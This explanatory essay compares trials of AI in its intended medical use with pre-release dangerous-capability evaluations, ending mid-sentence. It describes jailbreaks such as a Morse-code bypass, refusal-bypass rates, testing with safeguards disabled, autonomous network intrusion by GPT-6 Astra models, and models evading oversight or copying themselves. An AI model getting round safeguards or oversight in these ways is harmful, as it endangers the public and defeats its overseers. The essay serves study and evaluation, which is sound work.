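# Testing AI in its intended use or for dangerous capabilities: trials, audits and pre-release evaluations compared

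## The two kinds of test and the terms needed to compare them

AI systems go through two kinds of test. Domain validation checks whether a system is accurate and useful for a stated task, with the users and in the setting its maker intends. The task, users and setting make up the product's intended use, a term from medical device law. Dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as launching a cyberattack or making a pathogen. Each kind has supporters who want the law to require it.

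Advocates of domain validation are largely clinicians, statisticians, civil-rights researchers and others who have watched AI products fail in ordinary use. They want roughly the proof that a new drug needs. Advocates of capability evaluation worry about catastrophe, and many work in AI safety research, in government institutes or at the companies that train the largest models. Many people want both. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists research priorities drawn up with more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries. These priorities include dangerous-capability assessment and field tests that start small and controlled and then widen, as drug trials do.

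### One chatbot, two tests

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is old now but still a convenient example, because researchers put it through both kinds of test in the same year. It is a general-purpose model, meaning that OpenAI didn't build it for any single task and that many products run on it. People use such models to answer medical questions, among other things. A 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, found that 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

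In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether 1,298 UK adults made better medical decisions with help from an LLM. Three doctors wrote ten short cases of illness at home and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants worked through the cases as if the symptoms were their own. Some had help from GPT-4o or one of two other models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

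When the researchers gave the cases directly to GPT-4o, it named at least one relevant condition 94.7% of the time. People who used any of the three models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right response. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of its conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

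The weapons test appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's safety document for the model. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens, wrote questions on every main stage of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer them with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. This is an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a hazardous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without AI. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of low risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If the model had passed the "high" mark in any category, OpenAI's own rules would have required it to hold back the release until extra protections brought the score down to "medium".

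Both tests used GPT-4o and random assignment, but they have little else in common. The medical trial involved ordinary people and ordinary illnesses, and measured how often people with the chatbot decided correctly, compared with people without it. Such a result can help a regulator, a hospital or another deployer (an organization that puts an AI product to use) decide whether these patients should use the tool. The weapons test involved the model, partly with its refusals trained away, and people at two levels of skill. It measured how much the model helped with a hazard, and OpenAI, the developer, used the result to decide whether to release the model.

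If people cannot get the knowledge out of a chatbot, that is bad news about a medical product but can be mildly reassuring about a weapons risk. The reassurance is only mild because an attacker has reason to keep trying. Capability testers therefore work on elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time.

### Randomization and confidence intervals

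Random assignment lets chance decide who gets access to an AI system, so the groups with and without access are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned outpatients at a large public hospital in China to be offered a chatbot before their appointments or not. Only 17% of those with access used it, and the users were more often young, male, employed and on a first visit. Comparing users with non-users would therefore have mixed the effect of the chatbot with the effects of these differences.

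Chance can still make the groups unequal, particularly when they are small, and a confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result. In the UK trial, the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.45 to 2.13. If the researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. The UK trial's interval is entirely above 1, the ratio that would mean no difference.

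Intervals matter most when a score looks perfect. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o recognized all 28 of the most urgent cases, and the interval ran from 87.7% to 100%. A chatbot that missed one such case in ten in the long run would still recognize all 28 about one time in twenty. An interval accounts only for chance. If the written cases do not resemble what real patients type, adding more of them will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

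### The ladder of evidence

Evidence for domain validation can be roughly ranked by strength. The weakest kind is the retrospective test, in which researchers run a system on old records or prepared cases whose answers they already know. Such tests are inexpensive and can be quite convincing. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. When researchers tested it on stored images, its results agreed closely with those of eye doctors. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee accept this as good evidence that the software can detect the disease in photographs. It does not establish whether the software should guide referrals in a particular clinic, because the patients and image quality may differ there and the photograph leaves out the rest of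 the patient's history.

When a test uses prepared cases, its format can also shape the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 cases written by clinicians, in 16 variations each, and found that it rated 52% of emergencies as too mild. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, replied that the test had forced the tool to pick one of four letters and had suppressed clarifying questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot. The objection is fair, but people in the UK trial chatted freely and also did badly, so a more natural format does not by itself ensure good results.

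Real conversations are better material than prepared cases, but studying them retrospectively makes causes hard to identify. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analysed real ChatGPT conversations from four countries and found that the high-risk rate rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The newer models may have given riskier advice, or people may have asked them harder questions. The trend alone is not enough to tell which, because nobody assigned users to models at random.

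External validation, the next level up, repeats the test on data from hospitals, populations or periods that the developer did not use. Developers commonly split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Mukundan and colleagues point out that any quirk of the dataset then appears in both parts. For example, a model that reads X-rays may have learned something about the hospital the images came from, which a test at a second hospital can expose.

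The next step is silent deployment, in which the system runs on live cases as they arrive but staff do not see its output. Researchers later compare the output with what happened. This reveals problems with missing data and unfamiliar equipment without putting patients at risk. The method suits software that reads scans but is poorly suited to a public chatbot, because a conversation depends on someone reading the replies and answering them.

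In a prospective study, researchers fix a plan in advance, let people see and use the system, and follow events as they occur. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) is a recent example involving a chatbot in a primary care clinic. A prospective study with no comparison group cannot show what would have happened without the system.

The randomized trial supplies the comparison, and it sometimes reveals effects that grading answers would not have found. In the Chinese experiment, which covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits, access to the chatbot cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and raised the share with diagnostic testing by 2.7 points, from 23%. This may be because the chatbot, according to the logs, attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended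 diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Someone grading the answers could have noticed the cautious tone, but not that it would affect what doctors prescribed. Chen and colleagues do not claim to know whether patients were better off on balance.

"Randomized" describes how researchers formed the groups and doesn't guarantee that they measured something that matters. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), an experiment offered to 5,960 US adults, people who used a structured assistant more often felt prepared for a doctor's appointment than people who used a plain chatbot. Feeling prepared has some value, but it is not a health outcome. The UK trial also randomized people, but their illnesses were hypothetical.

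### Why an accurate alarm can be mostly wrong

Three measures describe any test that sorts cases into two groups. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test catches. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real, which is usually what the person responding to an alarm wants to know.

Suppose a medical chatbot warns users when they describe an emergency, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose also that one conversation in 1,000 involves an actual emergency. These are invented numbers. Over 100,000 conversations they give:

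| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of 5,090 alarms, 95 are real, a positive predictive value of 1.9%. The chatbot is right in 95% of conversations, and yet more than 98 of every 100 alarms are false. (A chatbot that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of conversations, so overall accuracy is not much of a guide here.) The general formula is:

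positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is how common the condition is among the people tested. If the same chatbot were used in a hospital emergency department where one patient in five has a true emergency, the value would rise to 83%, even though the software is unchanged. This is one reason a result from one setting may not hold in another. The formula also applies to a filter that screens for users who want to make a pathogen, and such users are presumably much rarer than people with chest pain.

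Any one of these figures alone can make a system look better than it is. A chatbot that sent everybody to hospital, for example, would have perfect sensitivity. GPT-4o got all 28 urgent psychiatric cases right, but it put only 19 of the other 84 cases in the right category.

### Capability, propensity, safeguard and threshold

The first term needed for dangerous-capability testing is capability, which means what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates capability evaluations from impact evaluations, which treat the AI's help as an intervention and measure its effect on people in real use. Most of the ladder above leads towards impact evaluation. An uplift trial falls somewhere between the two, since it measures an effect on people, but does so in a staged task and in order to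 judge the model.

Propensity is what a model tends to do. The chatbot in the Chinese hospital could surely have recommended an antibiotic without a warning, but it rarely did. In testing for dangers, Song and colleagues want evaluators to measure how often, and why, a model uses its abilities against its developer's wishes, for instance to evade oversight. Propensity is harder to measure than capability because it changes with the situation, so a tendency that never appears in the test may appear later.

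A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent the misuse of a capability, such as training a model to refuse or adding a filter that blocks certain questions. OpenAI made a version of GPT-4o without refusals so that testers could see the capability without that safeguard. Safeguards also need tests of their own. Song and colleagues mention a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw found only after release.

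A threshold is a level, fixed beforehand, at which a test result triggers some action. Medical trials have a similar standard, often the care people already get, and the chatbots in the UK trial fell short of it. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities usually describe an ability instead. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that in September 2026 the model became the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and released the model.

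## The case for testing AI in the setting where it will be used

Supporters of domain validation start from the complaint that many AI products do not do what their sellers claim. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued that most people who debate AI, including most of its critics, assume that the products work and go straight to whether they are fair, explainable or easy to abuse. A product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks, so selling it is hard to justify.

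### Products that failed in use

Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, drawing on a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalists had helped to compile. Some systems were built to do something impossible, such as predicting criminality from a face. In other cases, the engineers had made mistakes, the system had worked until it was used in real conditions, or the seller had exaggerated what it could do.

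In 2014 BBC reporters discovered that international students in the UK were getting other people to sit their English exams. The testing company, ETS, later used voice recognition to look for impostors. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and 39% as questionable, and found no problem with the other 3%. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, began cancelling visas even though it had nobody qualified to check these results. Experts for the two sides later put the error rate at between 1% and 30%. A trial run on recordings of known speakers could have narrowed that range before the Home Office cancelled any visas.

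The results from Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, depended heavily on its confidence threshold. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran the service at the default threshold, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 95% or 99%. But its own promotional material had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it did not know it needed to change anything. A test at 99% would not have shown how the service performed as that client used it.

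A collection of failures cannot be used to estimate what share of AI products fail, and some of the systems in this one did not use machine learning. Raji and colleagues also called the fear of AI escaping human control extremely premature, because AI would first have to work. That objection is out of date, since models can now find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance. Their point about individual products still holds, because a model that can break into a network may be poor at predicting which patients will fall ill.

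The paper's remedies are fairly conventional. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can already act against misleading claims about a product, and warranty law entitles buyers to goods fit for their ordinary purpose. Product liability is less certain, because as of 2022 defective software had never led to a product-liability verdict. The paper also recommends internal audits, technical standards and performance requirements in purchasing contracts. Before mass deployment, it requires at least that someone has adequately assessed what the product can do and communicated the result. It does not call for a clinical trial of every system.

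### Lessons from drugs and cars

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) makes a similar complaint about policy. It compares AI with medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve before sale, and argues that AI policy concentrates on risk and does too little to find out whether systems work. Any useful technology can do some harm, so a regulator has to judge whether the benefits are worth it, which requires evidence of the benefits. Doctors accept side effects from chemotherapy that they would never accept from a cough syrup. The institute thinks the evidence needed to make such judgments about AI is mostly missing.

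The institute also admits that the comparison with drugs is strained. A drug trial tests for an effect that everyone agreed on beforehand, while makers of general-purpose AI seldom claim anything specific enough to test. Patients also know that they are taking a drug, whereas employers, banks and police forces use AI on people who may never find out. A system can satisfy the employer while treating applicants badly, so testers have to decide whom it should work for.

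Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, review several industries and conclude that testing made them safer because it tracked real risks. The group includes academics and staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. Their best example is the car. The industry at first blamed drivers for accidents and responded with driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, and attention moved to how well a car protected its occupants in a crash, then in Europe to how well it protected pedestrians and cyclists. Testers changed what they measured as they learned how people were dying. The US road safety agency estimates that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012, although engineering and enforcement contributed to that figure as well as testing.

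Developers can test how AI will work in use without waiting for people to get hurt. Aircraft makers use simulations first, and drug trials proceed in stages to limit the danger. Weidinger and colleagues want AI developers to test early too, with tests that reflect how people will use the product, and to revise those tests after release. For example, if a developer learns after release that users often misunderstand and misapply the working code a model writes, it can start testing whether people can read the code. By the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI had considered how people interact with it.

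Red-teaming does not fill this gap, because it can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes using red-teaming to find failures and then field tests to measure their extent in regular use. The idea has reached people whose main worry is advanced AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted Raji and her coauthors' classification of failures and accepted that some problems appear only in realistic use, so even an informative test of the model cannot show whether the product works.

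### Is safety a property of the model?

So far the argument has concerned products that disappoint their users. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) extends it to deliberate misuse, which capability testers care about most. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, object to an assumption so common that people rarely state it: that a model is safe or unsafe in itself, and that testers can find out which by examining it.

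Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal uses an email to trick the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and might mention a project deadline and include a request to click on something. All the harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to when it writes the email. A developer therefore couldn't stop the model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

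The essay finds the same pattern in more frightening cases. Someone who wants to make a bioweapon would mostly ask questions about general laboratory biology, so a model that could never help such a person would have to refuse to help any bioengineer. A propagandist can ask a perfectly honest model for accurate summaries and then twist them. Research on vaccine hesitancy found that true but misleading posts on social media had about 50 times the impact of false ones. These people can get help without defeating the model's safeguards as long as they don't reveal their purpose, so better training against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) would not solve the problem.

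Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for material that is objectionable however it is used, such as sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorized. They originally also listed sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Many developers refuse all requests for nude images anyway, and they consider this a worthwhile trade because refusing those requests gives up much less than refusing to write emails would.

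Four recommendations follow:

- Put most defences outside the model, at the places where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of known malicious sites stop phishing no matter who or what wrote the message.
- Measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. By this standard, the authors judged in 2024 that openly available models added little risk in the automated discovery of security flaws but a substantial amount in intimate imagery without consent.
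- Use red-teaming as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, since the answer to whether anyone can misuse a model is always yes.
- Give the job to outsiders. A developer that builds the best possible hacking system around its own model may learn that it is about to release something dangerous that it cannot fix, so it has a reason not to look.

The third recommendation is also to test capabilities, but to use the results differently. The essay's example was a model that could carry out a whole cyberattack, from scanning social media profiles to hiding its traces. Models have since become so much better at hacking that the 2024 judgment about security flaws needs redoing.

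Narayanan and Kapoor do not ask for clinical trials of every system. They even exclude people's overreliance on bad medical or legal advice from their essay's scope, and say that studying models makes sense for those harms.

Replying in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) accepts many of these points but rejects the general rule. Cullen argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and that deciding which takes skill and care. The essay's treatment of nude images supports this reply. If a blanket refusal can be a good trade, the decision depends on how many honest users it would frustrate and how much harm it would prevent. Emails are at one end of that scale and abuse images at the other. Detailed instructions for making a known pathogen more contagious are presumably much nearer to the abuse images,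 because few people have an honest need for them. The disagreement is then about how many dangerous requests look like ordinary ones, which testers can investigate case by case.

### A sepsis alarm and recalled devices

The best-known evidence for the critics' case predates chatbots. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the scores against what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

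At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct. It also mostly flagged patients whom doctors were already treating. It flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in time in just 7% of sepsis cases. Such models are commonly judged by how often they score a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 50% is no better than chance. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan researchers found 63%.

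In 2022 Epic revised the model, changed its definition of sepsis onset, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. The study that exposed the problem was an external validation using existing records, which provides much weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Any large hospital could have done the same kind of study before it started using the model.

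Recalls of medical devices provide broader but less conclusive evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study by Lee and colleagues (2025) in JAMA Health Forum, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them in 182 events, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and most of the recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical trial (US device law often accepts similarity to an existing product instead). The timing suggests that testing before sale missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use, but it does not establish that trials would have caught them. Listed companies made roughly half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, which may be because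 their products have more users to notice a fault.

### Chatbots with and without people

Epic's model failed when researchers compared its scores with real cases. In the UK trial of medical chatbots, the three models working alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The gap was much larger for naming a relevant condition, as the previous section described.

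Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted this. They gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the conditions in their ten cases. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. For some conditions, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient and talk to each chatbot. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had difficulty with different cases.

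This result counts against the concession that Narayanan and Kapoor made about medical advice. Anyone who had studied only the models would have judged them too favourably.

The trial is also old for this field. Its participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024, and all three are now far behind the best models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but do not know whether their users would do better too. A stronger model could perhaps fix some of the failures. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and people chose from these lists little better than chance. A better model would presumably give a better list. It might also ask more questions, as a doctor does, when a user leaves out an important symptom, but only a new trial with people could establish whether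 it does so with worried users at home.

### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Researchers have studied a more carefully designed product, AI Consult, at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must read a red warning before continuing but can ignore the advice.

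*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much work it took to fit the tool into a consultation. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and taking them back was uncomfortable. In another early version, dismissing a red warning could repeatedly trigger another check and another warning. A benchmark of GPT-4o's medical knowledge would not have revealed either problem.

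Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, and the effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. The results call for caution because several of the authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, and because the doctors were judging written notes. A tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care.

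A later randomized trial at the same chain addressed part of this problem. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers checked for treatment failure by telephone, without knowing which group each patient was in.

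Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted odds were lower with AI although the raw failure rate was higher, probably because the two groups of clinicians were unevenly spread over the clinics. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one extra per 1,000 patients.

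The notes did improve again. With AI, the odds that reviewers judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in fewer than one in five cases, which may explain part of the gap between the notes and the outcomes.

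The trial may also have been too small to detect a realistic benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from an on-screen warning. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the study. They also warn that finding no safety problem is not evidence that care with the tool is equally safe, because severe harms are too rare to compare in a group of this size. The result is sobering for critics who want proof of benefit, because a competent trial with thousands of patients left open whether a carefully built tool helped them.

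### How little evidence of this kind exists

Few AI products have faced even that much testing. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) used language models to search the main American trial registry and identified 8,532 studies of AI in medicine up to April 2026. Only 30.5% of them were randomized. About 38% were retrospective tests and 21% were silent deployments, so in well over half of the studies the AI had no influence on anyone's care. The median study enrolled 193 people, about a fiftieth of the number in the Kenyan trial. Only 9% of the studies concerned AI that recommends treatments, where a mistake can reach the patient most directly, and just 2.2% took place in Africa.

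The registry misses some work because hospitals often introduce software as a quality improvement without registering it. In *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) reviewed more than 2,000 records from 2011 to 2025 and found only ten published studies of AI that clinicians had used with real patients in primary care. Six were randomized trials. In one, software that reads heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weak heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. In another, a model that searched medical records for signs of dementia did not increase diagnoses when clinics used it alone. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither found a benefit.

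One of the ten studies also illustrates how a capable system can fail in an ordinary clinic. It tested, at two Australian practices, software that detects glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs. The software could analyse the photographs of only 277 of the 414 patients, so its accuracy on those 277 is of little use to the other third.

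## The case for testing models for dangerous capabilities before release

The clinicians in Kenya and the volunteers in the UK were all trying to get medical decisions right. Trials like theirs test a model's intended use, so they leave out people who would misuse it, such as someone trying to break into a clinic's computers. A model could do well in every trial of this kind and still be very useful to criminals. People who worry about catastrophe therefore want developers to find out what a model can do, whatever its purpose, before the public gets access.

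### Why the test has to come before release

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early and unusually full version of this argument. The 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. They argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could do extreme harm even in a setting that looks safe, so someone has to examine the model as well as the setting. By extreme harm they meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a war between states. They were responding to the many plans for governing AI at the time, including the draft EU AI Act, that concentrated on risky settings.

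*Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists nine abilities to test for, including attacking computer systems, helping to build weapons, manipulating people and spreading copies of itself. A developer may not intend a model to have any of them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview to a general skill with complex software, since a model that can understand and change a program can also find its weaknesses. A trial of the model's intended use, programming, would have measured how much faster programmers worked, not how well the model could hack.

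The argument for testing before release is that some mistakes may be impossible to correct afterward. Manufacturers of AI medical devices have recalled dozens of products, as the previous section described. A recall works fairly well when the first failures are small and the maker can get the product back. But an engineered pathogen could spread before anyone connected it with a chatbot. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) also cannot retrieve downloaded copies, and anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, as OpenAI deliberately did with GPT-4o.

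Keeping a model's weights secret only slows the spread of dangerous abilities. The Decoder reports that, on 70 hacking tasks set by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models with downloadable weights did as well in 2026 as the best closed models had four to five months earlier. At the start of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI warns that this gap does not predict how soon downloadable models will match the larger jumps in ability of spring 2026. If it stays about the same, though, defenders will have a few months between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first downloadable one.

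People also find new uses for a model after its release. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had been available for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to reason in steps made it much better at solving problems, with no change to the model itself. Shevlane and colleagues took this as a reason to search hard for hidden abilities before release and to keep testing afterwards.

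They wanted testing to start long before release. A developer would test smaller models before a large training run, repeat the tests during the run, and test again before its own staff used the finished model. If the findings were bad enough, it would pause training.

Shevlane and colleagues suggested a rule for combining capability and propensity. The developer should assume, pessimistically, that somebody will misuse the model or that it will pursue harmful goals of its own. If the model's abilities would then be enough for extreme harm, the developer should treat it as highly dangerous. The developer would need very strong protections against misuse and strong evidence that the model behaves as intended.

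They left out the risk that a model does an important job badly, for which they cited Raji and colleagues. They thought existing accuracy tests would mostly deal with that risk, which looks too optimistic after the British trial of medical chatbots.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A capability evaluation begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and what they would need from the AI. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a test of two OpenAI models in which the threat was a model breaking into a company's network on its own. According to AISI, the network's designers had planned for attacks, had the design reviewed and had not deliberately left a way in. Other threats need different tests. To test whether a chatbot could help novices make a pathogen, testers need human participants, as OpenAI had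 for GPT-4o.

The next step is to find tasks that simulate the harm, since testers cannot attack a real company. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a security firm, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, helped review its defences. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes a task in which the model started with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI gave it that objective but no advice on how to reach it.

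Then comes elicitation. AISI ran the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled and let them work for many hours. It also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, for comparison. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of successful runs:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
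| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve runs succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the true success rate. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain the difference from the older model. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to check them and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

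To decide what to do about a success rate, a developer needs to compare it with a threshold. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws, but a model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only the desired outcome. Zero Energy tests this second ability almost directly, and AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower.

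The last step is a decision about safeguards or release. In August 2026, while still preparing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model's early results were too strong to rule out the "Critical" level. It delayed the release, and days later offered approved defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It also trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky.

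The tests therefore changed the release date and the protections but did not prevent the release. It is less clear whether the protections are good enough. About one forbidden request in twelve still got through, and an attacker can try again, so much depends on whether OpenAI notices the attempts and closes the account. AISI's result is not evidence either way, because AISI tested the model without its safeguards.

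### The gaps in the network test

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, and no person or AI responded to the attack. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protective features because it did not work well inside the simulation. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users, no old systems and no cloud services, which most organizations now depend on. AISI had intended the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the setup let them reach protected internal systems without doing so.

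Some of these differences made the task easier than a real attack, especially the missing security staff and the setup mistake. Others could have made it harder, because old systems and careless users are often the weak points of a real company. AISI also thinks better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results. It advises reading the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for attacks on a network like this one, but less obviously right for attacks on a company with a competent security team, which the test did not include.

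Success in every run also means that strong models can now be compared on Zero Energy only by time and cost. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy before 2027. AISI had access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model a few days later, and the public learned of AISI's result about two weeks after that.

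### Best performance and typical performance

A hospital that is choosing a chatbot wants to know how it performs on an ordinary day, because its patients will get the bad answers along with the good ones. An attacker can throw away the failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

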